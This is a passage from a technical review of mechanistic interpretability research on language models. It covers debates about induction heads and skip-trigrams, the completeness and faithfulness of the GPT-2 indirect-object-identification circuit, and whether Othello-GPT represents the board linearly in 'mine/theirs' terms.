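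Shlegeris also questioned whether induction is the main thing these heads do or only what they do on some texts. Olah thought most of them mainly do induction, although he had checked this only informally, by looking at many examples. He also argued that describing a component imprecisely is different from missing that it has several functions. For example, if a supposed golden retriever detector turns out to respond to floppy ears on any dog, it still detects one thing. Shlegeris agreed that the scrubbing results didn't settle this question.

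Another LessWrong experiment tested the claim that induction works whatever A and B are. Its author gave a two-layer attention-only model random sequences that ended in the pattern A B … A, and compared the odds of B with its odds after shuffling the earlier tokens. Almost every token showed a clear induction effect, but its strength varied greatly. Tokens with vectors similar to B's also became more likely, by about half as much as B. One possible reason is that each head in this model passes information through only 32 dimensions, which may be too few to copy any token exactly.

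### Whether one-layer models are sets of skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues had made a stronger claim about single-layer attention-only models, which they described as ensembles of bigrams and *skip-trigrams*. A bigram predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram also uses one earlier token, so "keep" earlier in the text and "in" as the current token make "mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues wrote that researchers can read these patterns off the weights without running the model. They acknowledged that the tables of patterns are far too large to remember, but held that no "algorithmic mystery" remains.

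Shlegeris, who had at first read this as a mathematical equivalence, posted a counterexample. In it, a model sees only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and has to predict the last letter from the first three. Knowing only the first letter, or only the second, leaves T and F equally likely.

Skip-trigrams can't solve this because their effects simply add up. Let s(A) be the amount by which an A in the text favours T over F, and define s(B), s(C) and s(D) in the same way. Getting all four strings right requires

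s(A) + s(C) > 0 and s(B) + s(D) > 0,

s(A) + s(D) < 0 and s(B) + s(C) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four numbers is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that it is negative. The current letter is always Q, so bigrams contribute the same amount every time and don't help.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task. If the string starts with B, the first head puts nearly all its attention on B and adds nothing to the output. If the string starts with A, the head attends to the second letter and makes T more likely if that letter is C and F more likely if it is D. The second head handles strings that start with B in the same way, but with T and F swapped. This works because a head's attention weights sum to one, so attending more to B means attending less to everything else. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned this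 dependence in a footnote but didn't explore its consequences.

In his reply, Olah welcomed the example. He thought of it as skip-trigrams competing for attention, much as one protein can block another from binding to a third. He didn't think this made skip-trigrams the wrong way to understand one-layer models. He explained that the paper's description of independent skip-trigram models referred to independence between heads, not between the skip-trigrams within a head. He had known about the competition but hadn't realized that it could produce this behaviour.

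The two therefore agreed on the mathematics, and the claim of an exact equivalence is false. They still disagreed about how much the weights reveal on their own. Shlegeris imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in Python code, attends to the language's keywords and adds nothing to the output. A researcher reading its skip-trigrams from the weights would miss that it adds nothing in code. He concluded that interpretability must account for the kind of text a model processes.

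Olah was more worried about explanations that hold only on a particular kind of text, because he wanted to know whether models would be safe in unfamiliar situations. He had once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He began to find an interesting explanation, but on general text the same components often did mainly other things.

It is less clear how well skip-trigrams approximate trained one-layer models. According to Shlegeris, some unpublished experiments by trainees showed that skip-trigrams describe these models "somewhat but not excellently". In 2023, Anthropic designed a small task that seemed to require interference between several attention heads. A forum commenter pointed out that two heads are enough, one that copies tokens and one that suppresses them, and suspected that Anthropic had missed this solution because it was thinking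 in skip-trigrams.

### Induction heads in larger models

The link between previous-token heads and induction heads appears in larger models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights of GPT-2 small to calculate how strongly each component can read the output of each earlier one. For all five heads with high behavioural induction scores, the strongest input to the keys from any other head comes from the same previous-token head.

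But these five heads are only part of the mechanism. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Ablating the five heads removed 60.8% of this improvement. Ablating a group of 30 heads linked by their weights removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size. Most of the other 25 heads had little effect individually, so they probably act as backups. Wang repeated the group ablation in other models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and the result held. A behavioural score can therefore identify real induction heads but miss much of the mechanism.

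*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same link. Ablating eight or nine previous-token heads in three other models reduced the models' accuracy at continuing repeated sequences to zero or nearly zero. But accuracy was below 5% before ablation, and in one model ablating random heads also cut it from 4.8% to 1.3%.

Induction in larger models also goes beyond exact repetition. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguished *token induction heads*, which copy one token at a time, from *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Meta's Llama-2-7b, ablating the token heads soon destroyed the ability to copy nonsense, while the ability to translate lasted much longer. Ablating the concept heads had the reverse effect. Ablating either group had little effect on copying ordinary English words, since the other group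 could still copy them. Without its token heads, the model also began to paraphrase sentences it would normally copy word for word.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar range in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match rhymes, translations or opposites. In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and then predicts another line break. The query and key match a vowel sound instead of a token, but the copying works as it does in a literal induction head. This supports Olsson and colleagues' prediction that induction heads in large models would complete patterns approximately. A score that counts only exact repetitions misses such heads, even when researchers calculate it on ordinary text.

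The broadest claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, has held up less well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with *function vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. Inserting the average output of such a head into a prompt with scrambled answers helps the model answer correctly. The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each test prompt contained ten worked examples of a task and one new question.

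Yin and Steinhardt first found that ablating induction heads reduced accuracy. But function vector heads also tend to have high induction scores, so these ablations had removed some function vector heads too. When they spared the strongest function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

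Much of the conflict with the 2022 paper arises because the teams measured different things. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, and explicitly distinguished this from learning a task from examples. By their measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three further models. It also found that ablating induction heads did more damage at later positions in the text, while the damage from ablating function vector heads soon levelled off.

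Induction heads may still contribute indirectly to learning from examples. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function vector heads began with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop the more complex one. They haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still appear.

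## Whether the indirect object circuit is complete

Induction heads also appear in the most studied circuit in any language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main competitor is "John", the subject. They called the task *indirect object identification* (IOI).

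*Interpretability in the Wild* uses prompts generated from 15 templates and measures the *logit difference*, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Both figures compare just the two names. Among all possible words, the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%.

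### What the 26 heads do

The proposed algorithm is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attributed it to 26 attention heads in seven classes. They worked backwards from the output, each time looking for the heads that most affected the components they had already identified. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

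1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John". Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, attend to the word after it. Both groups signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
2. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Three *name mover heads* attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

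The team also found two classes of heads it had not expected. *Negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. The team discovered *backup name mover heads* when it ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over their function. It added the eight strongest backup heads to the circuit.

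The explanation covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

### The score of 87% and the authors' own doubts

To measure faithfulness, the team mean-ablated every head outside the circuit at every token position, using averages from prompts with three different names, none repeated. An early version had used averages over ordinary IOI prompts, and ablating the duplicate token and induction heads then seemed to do little harm. Those averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. With the three-name averages, the circuit alone had a logit difference about 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the full value.

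A circuit can get a high score and still be missing parts. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task, either one passes the test without the other. Wang and colleagues added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. They performed alike when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. The full circuit passed the easier completeness tests and the smaller one failed them, but both did similarly badly on the hardest test.

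The paper already contained evidence that the circuit was incomplete. It also correctly predicted that if the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding the same sentence about John had no such effect.

A later LessWrong post repeated the indirect object's name less conspicuously, using prompts in which John and Mary go to "Mary Park" rather than a place such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". The rule "discard any name that occurs twice" therefore omits whatever determines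 which repeats the model suppresses. Wang and colleagues had listed the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads among the things they didn't understand.

### Variengien's retest

Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's main authors, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing and posted the results as a comment under the paper's LessWrong announcement. He took the replacement activations from prompts with the same template but a different subject and indirect object. In the first test, information could pass through any MLP on its way along the circuit, as the paper had assumed. In the second, the circuit's heads could only pass information to each other directly.

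| Test | Share of the logit difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation of heads outside the circuit (2022 paper) | 87% | not given |
| Causal scrubbing, all MLPs allowed | 50% | 57 points |
| Causal scrubbing, direct connections only | 22% | 64 points |

The standard deviations, which are larger than the averages, measure how much individual prompts differ. With Variengien's 100 samples, the averages themselves are uncertain by only about six percentage points, so noise can't explain the drop from 87%. The spread also counts against the circuit, because if the scores are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model prefers the wrong name on about a fifth of prompts in the first test and over a third in the second. Variengien didn't know the cause, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model.

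He gave two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. The first was that resampling does more damage here than mean ablation. An activation from a single prompt can push the model towards a specific wrong name, whereas an average over many prompts favours no particular name.

His second reason was that causal scrubbing keeps paths, while the original test kept nodes. Suppose a circuit diagram shows head P feeding head Q, and Q feeding head R. In the real model, R also reads P's output directly from the residual stream. R contributes 3 to the logit difference, 2 through Q and 1 through the direct connection from P. A test that keeps nodes leaves all three heads running normally, so R contributes 3 and the circuit scores 100%. A test that keeps paths lets R receive P's real output only through Q. The direct connection carries P's output from a different prompt, so R contributes 2 and the circuit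 scores 67%. In the IOI circuit, the original test let the name movers read the induction heads' output directly, although in the diagram that information passes through the S-inhibition heads.

Variengien wrote that he didn't really know how to interpret the numbers. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the logit difference, but that many other paths matter and nobody can describe them briefly. He found the explanation worse than he had expected from the 87%, though he didn't think the scores were low enough to strongly doubt the paper's claims.

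A reviewer in LessWrong's annual review of older posts was harsher and cited the retest as evidence that the circuit was "importantly incomplete". The same reviewer thought the circuit was probably overfitted to the average logit difference. If the model has a difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 7 on one and 0 on the other, the averages match even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts. According to the review, the circuit does poorly when researchers instead average the size of its error on each prompt. The reviewer also complained that early versions of the paper described the task as producing "Mary", when the team only measured whether "Mary" scored higher than "John".

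The reviewer, who rated the paper 4, acknowledged that nobody could have run causal scrubbing at the time because the IOI work had helped inspire it. Another reviewer rated the paper 9, partly for discovering backup and negative heads. Those discoveries don't depend on the circuit being complete, since one clear example is enough to show that such heads exist.

### Six choices behind one percentage

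Variengien's two reasons correspond to two of the six choices that Miller and colleagues identified in ablation experiments. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same combination of choices. They varied three of the six choices for the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads | Not varied |
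| What to ablate | Nodes, edges (single connections), whole paths | Nodes | Edges: much higher, median well over 100% |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, another input | Mean | Another input: lower |
| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Specified | All: lower |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to an altered one | Remove | Not varied |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside | Not varied |

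The result for edges is awkward for the original paper, which specified the circuit as connections at particular token positions but tested only the nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit, the average score was close to 150%. The isolated circuit favoured the correct name much more strongly than the full model does, so the ablated connections must include some that weaken this preference.

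This also complicates Variengien's second reason, because cutting extra connections raised the score in this experiment but lowered it in the example with P, Q and R. Miller and colleagues didn't test whole paths, which they thought would take too much computation in most cases, and Variengien used different replacement prompts. Neither experiment shows which of these differences accounts for the 50%.

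Even with the original method, smaller decisions changed the result. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute each average, and it was higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence. It also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first gave their circuit substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

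Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges if the circuit consists of edges, and specific positions if it specifies them. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name at all. A commenter objected that averages over ordinary web text should work as well as zeros for that purpose, and that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless one names the set of texts. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording was imprecise.

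The mismatch also affects algorithms that search for circuits automatically. An earlier study tested three of them on tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known, and none recovered the circuits fully. But the study used zero ablation to define the correct circuits and resampling to search for them. Some connections carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input, so resampling could not show that they mattered. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and applied all three algorithms to edges, each one recovered the circuits perfectly.

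### What the newer benchmarks fix

Benchmarks can at least test every method the same way. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed the tasks, the models and the replacement prompt for each test prompt. One of the benchmark's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. Its four tasks include IOI, and its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

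Mueller and colleagues also split faithfulness in two, because researchers had used the word for different goals. One metric rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, the *circuit–model distance*, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so a score of 150% counts as an error just as 50% does. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the model's connections, the distance is

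∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with 0 as the best value. Using many sizes means that nobody has to choose a cut-off for how large a circuit may be.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75 and the best entries reached 0.02. One standard method had a distance of 0.03 when it estimated the importance of connections with the benchmark's replacement prompts, but 0.29 when it used mean ablation. The final test was the same for both, so this is the mismatch that Miller and colleagues described, now in a trained language model.

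A distance of 0.02 is weak evidence that a method works for small circuits, which are the ones a person has some hope of understanding. Circuits with less than 2% of the connections make up only 2% of the range of k, so a method could recover nothing at those sizes, match the model perfectly at all others, and still score 0.02. MIB also tests only whether a method finds the right components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks have largely neglected the next step, explaining what the components do, and proposes a benchmark for it.

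Fixing the test doesn't guarantee that it picks the better circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made many rivals to the published IOI circuit, all of the same size, by swapping some of its 963 connections for others. They checked whether the circuit with higher faithfulness, measured as similarity to the model's output probabilities, also gave the model's answer more often on new prompts. With resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of comparisons between the published circuit and a rival, with an average loss in those cases of a third of a percentage point. With mean ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 33.9% of comparisons, with an average loss of 6.6 points. However, Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better, so the 33.9% partly reflects disagreement between the two kinds of ablation. The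 published circuit gave the model's answer 99% of the time, which suggests that it usually picks the same name as the model even if it gets the strength of the preference wrong.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, responds to the problem by reporting several measures instead of one. These include tests of whether a search finds the same circuit on resampled data and whether an IOI circuit still works on prompts with two-sentence contexts.

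Circuits often fail that second kind of test. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of the IOI task that differed in features such as sentence structure or the number of people, and found a circuit for each. They compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version's prompts, and in the seventh neither did. This fits the original team's suspicion, voiced on LessWrong, that each template uses a slightly different circuit and that theirs was the most active one across the whole set.

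The circuit also varies between models with the same architecture. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, searched for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from a second prompt, make the model give the second prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads and five other models with the same architecture needed two each, although all six were at least 98.9% accurate. The five shared a training recipe and differed from each other only in their random seed, but with a threshold of 95% for a successful copy, some of them needed three heads. These sets are much smaller than the original 26-head circuit because copying a finished answer doesn't require the heads that compute it.

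## Whether an Othello-playing model represents the board linearly

The heads in a circuit exchange information through the residual stream, so a full explanation of the circuit has to cover how the stream encodes that information. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks encode the properties they use as directions in activation space. If so, linear probes can find these properties, and researchers can trace each one back to the heads and MLPs that contributed to it. Both tasks become much harder if the hypothesis is wrong.

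An early test involved a small transformer that plays the board game Othello. The 2022 paper that introduced it seemed to find a non-linear representation of the board. In March 2023, a blog post showed that the same model represents the board linearly, though not in terms of black and white pieces.

### A board that linear probes couldn't find

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

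In *Emergent world representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares and no description of the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

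The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes in any layer was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, reached 1.7%. Their error rate on the random network never fell below 25.4%, which suggests that they weren't simply working out the position themselves from traces of the moves. Training had evidently put information into Othello-GPT's activations that made the position much easier to recover.

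To find out whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues chose a disc, for example a white one on E6, and used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the non-linear probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, and compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

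The paper concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This was a reasonable reading, since the linear probes had failed, the non-linear ones had succeeded, and edits based on the non-linear ones had changed the model's moves as predicted. But the model might have encoded some simpler properties linearly, which the non-linear probe combined to compute the colours.

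### The neuron that led to "mine" and "theirs"

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought this second explanation was more likely. He distrusted gradient descent as an editing method because it can push activations far from anything the model normally computes. In March 2023 he published *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a reanalysis of the released model. The main experiments took him about 20 hours.

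Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg had already made opposing forecasts, which Nanda learned about only later. Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had expected the representation to be truly non-linear. These forecasts make it harder to dismiss the result as a convenient reinterpretation after the fact.

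Nanda started without a probe, by comparing how the model rated a disc on square C0 (he numbers the squares from zero) in two games that differed only in their 30th move. Playing on C0 was legal in one game and illegal in the other. He then copied the activations of individual neurons from the first game into the second. Copying a single neuron's activation in layer 5 restored 75% of the difference in C0's logit.

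Next, he looked at the positions in which this neuron was most active. In some, D1 was white and E2 was black, while in others the colours were reversed. Within a game, the neuron tended to be active on every other move. The squares C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal. If D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 one of the player's own, a new disc on C0 traps the one on D1, which makes the move legal. The pattern that activates the neuron is always the same in terms of "mine" and "theirs", although its colours swap every turn.

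Nanda trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and their directions were nearly opposite. The probe for Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns once he swapped its labels, although it was less accurate in the corners.

### Why a probe for black and white fails

A disc's colour can be worked out from whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then c = t × m.

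| Player to move | t | Owner of the disc | m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Mine | +1 | Black (+1) |
| Black | +1 | Theirs | −1 | White (−1) |
| White | −1 | Mine | +1 | White (−1) |
| White | −1 | Theirs | −1 | Black (+1) |

Suppose that the activations encode t and m as two directions and contain no other information about the colour. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form at + bm + d, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require

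a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0,

and the two white rows require

a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0.

Adding the first pair shows that d is positive, but adding the second pair shows that it is negative, so no choice of weights works. Skip-trigrams couldn't solve Shlegeris's task with four strings for the same reason.

A piece's colour is the product of t, which is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and m, which is 1 when the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A linear probe can read the colour if Black is to move in every position, because the colour is then m, or if White is, because it is then −m. It cannot do so when the two kinds of position are pooled. A non-linear probe can multiply t by m, and Nanda suspected that the probe in the 2022 paper had done so.

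This explanation requires the model to encode whose turn it is as well as whose disc it is. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new copy of the model and found that a linear probe could identify the next player with over 99% accuracy. Counting moves isn't always enough to identify the next player, because a player with no legal move has to pass. When Baldwin pushed the activations along the probe's direction in an early layer, the model mostly switched to moves that were legal for the other player.

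The argument about signs doesn't explain why the original linear probes were still right about 80% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplies the missing part by measuring how well one can predict the board from simple facts about the moves. A classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores all later flips is 80% accurate. In Garg's rerun, the linear probe for black and white reached only 74%. If 80% is the floor and 100% the ceiling, the probe recovers

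(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

of the available range. The linear score in the 2022 paper therefore wasn't even weak evidence that the model represents black and white linearly. For "mine" and "theirs", the floor is 81% and a linear probe reaches 99%, which is more than nine-tenths of the range. Simple facts about who placed which disc can't account for that.

### From a few edits to a systematic test

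Nanda's edit was much simpler than the original one. For a given square, he took the component of the activations after layer 4 along the direction from "theirs" to "mine" and reversed its sign. In his first example, this single change made the model predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

Nanda called the edits the weakest part of his investigation. They were the first few cases he tried, and he ran no systematic benchmark. Some worked only after he adjusted the size of the change or moved it to layer 3, and flipping two discs at once was less reliable. Newly legal moves also scored lower than moves that were already legal. An ordinary legal move had a log-probability of about −2, or a probability of 14%, and an illegal one about −11, or 0.002%. An edit might raise a move from −11 to −4, or 2%, a huge increase that still left it well below other legal moves. He had also made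 the probe's task easier by leaving out games with passes and the first and last five moves of each game.

Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg addressed most of these problems in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained a single set of probes on both players' moves, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". To edit a square, they added the direction for its new state to the residual stream at every layer. They used 1,000 test positions and the error measure from the 2022 paper. Flipping a disc reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. They also removed discs, which the original team hadn't tried, and the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

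They also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs' squares reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit is cruder than setting the square's state directly, but the result suggests that the model also uses information about flips.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello models and got nearly the same probe accuracies. They knew of Nanda's post, so their work isn't fully independent, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on one set of weights. The table gives the best layer's accuracy in each case.

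| Probe | Original paper, 2022 | Same model, September 2023 | New model, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | Not reported |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | Not reported | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results "do not contradict" those of the original team. That is true of the measurements, because they also found a gap between linear and non-linear probes for black and white. But they explained the gap differently, and the original team's conclusion that the representation is essentially non-linear was wrong.

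The critique also strengthened the original paper's main claim, that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it to choose moves. Gradient descent against a non-linear probe is flexible enough that it might change a model's output without altering anything the model normally uses. Adding a fixed vector is much less flexible, and it worked at least as well. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. These results don't settle how a model computes the board or whether having one amounts to having a world model.

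### What a probe can miss or misread

Linear probes were misleading in 2022 because researchers had chosen the wrong labels. Black and white are the natural categories for a person watching the game, but the model predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for each if the colours are swapped. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a model. A failed linear probe shows only that the property it was trained to predict isn't linearly readable. A closely related property may be, but the probe doesn't show which one, and in this case the clue came from a neuron.

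A successful probe can mislead too, because the model may not use the information the probe recovers. Hazineh and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover most of the board even from a single-layer model, but editing the model's representation of the board had no clear effect on its moves. In their eight-layer model, edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, although probes there were about as accurate as in any other layer. Presumably the model has already used the board by then, and the information remains in the residual stream.

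The same caution applies to newer results on the game's rules. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that distinguish legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations. The probes also distinguish three kinds of illegal move, such as placing a disc on an occupied square. The researchers leave causal tests to future work, so it is unclear whether the model relies on the directions the probes found.

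Probes also pick up properties that are only correlated with the one they were trained to detect. Nanda at first thought he had found many neurons in layer 4 that compute whether a square is blank. This puzzled him because a single attention layer should be able to compute that by checking whether anyone has played there. The neurons' outputs turned out to match the directions that raise the logits of particular moves even more closely than his probe's "blank" directions. Only a blank square can be a legal move, so a probe in a late layer can detect blank squares partly from the moves the model is about to predict.

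Baldwin had a similar problem when editing discs. Flipping the disc on A1 also flipped the one on B2 in the model's internal board, and the model then gave a legal move on B4 too low a probability. The probe's directions for the two squares overlap. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the model stores the squares that way or the probe had learned a correlation between neighbouring squares.

In a harder case, Baldwin trained a model on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. But a probe on a model that had never seen such games during training reached 93%, because a player who favours a corner tends to leave discs near it. Edits along the probe's direction sometimes changed the model's first choice of move but never fully removed the old preference, and they also disturbed the model's representation of the board.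 Probes with 99% accuracy had produced precise edits for discs but poor ones for the favoured corner, so a researcher can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model uses a direction for that property and nothing else.

### How far the hypothesis extends

Nanda took his result as moderate evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. He also warned that Othello is much simpler than language and that the model had room for a representation that uses many dimensions. Two directions for each of the 64 squares take up 128 of the 512 dimensions in its residual stream.

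A deeper difficulty is that researchers decide what to count as a property. In an example Wattenberg contributed to the 2023 paper, a model of physics has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it is linear in squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. If researchers may always redefine the property until a linear probe works, no result can count against the hypothesis. The Othello result is less vulnerable to this objection than most, because "mine" and "theirs" determine which moves are legal, edits along those directions change the model's moves, and Olah had predicted a linear representation before anyone had found one.

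Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, discuss a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, and a weak version, that they represent some of them that way. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a failure for one property or model doesn't rule out linear representation in the others. They therefore propose that any claim of linear representation should specify the model, layer, property and data.

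There is plenty of evidence for linear representations of particular properties, and the survey lists studies that found them for sentiment, the location of places and grammatical number, among others. Some of these results are stronger than others. Garg reports that linear probes for the coordinates of places around the world recover 63 to 77% of the range above what can be predicted from the spelling of the names. Probes that read a user's age, gender or education from a chatbot's activations do no better than a classifier given only the text of the conversation, although this doesn't rule out an internal representation.

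Other studies found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and that several models represent the numbers used in addition as a spiral. Researchers could not find a linear representation for some relations between words. In two models, for example, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the rarer relation between a company and its chief executive was not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for language models, but that directions are a useful approximation for many properties.

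A linear probe can succeed even when the underlying shape is a circle. Number the days from 0 to 6 and place day k at the angle 2πk/7. A probe for day j can use the weighted sum

cos(2πj/7) · x + sin(2πj/7) · y = cos(2π(k − j)/7),

where x and y are the coordinates of day k. The sum is largest when k = j, so seven such probes identify every day correctly. Nobody looking only at their accuracy would learn that Sunday is next to Monday.

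Something similar may be true of Othello-GPT. Linear probes for 64 squares with three states each give 192 directions, and training them separately doesn't reveal how the directions are related. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that gives each square s a vector r and each state c a vector f, and scores every combination as

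score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ B f(c),

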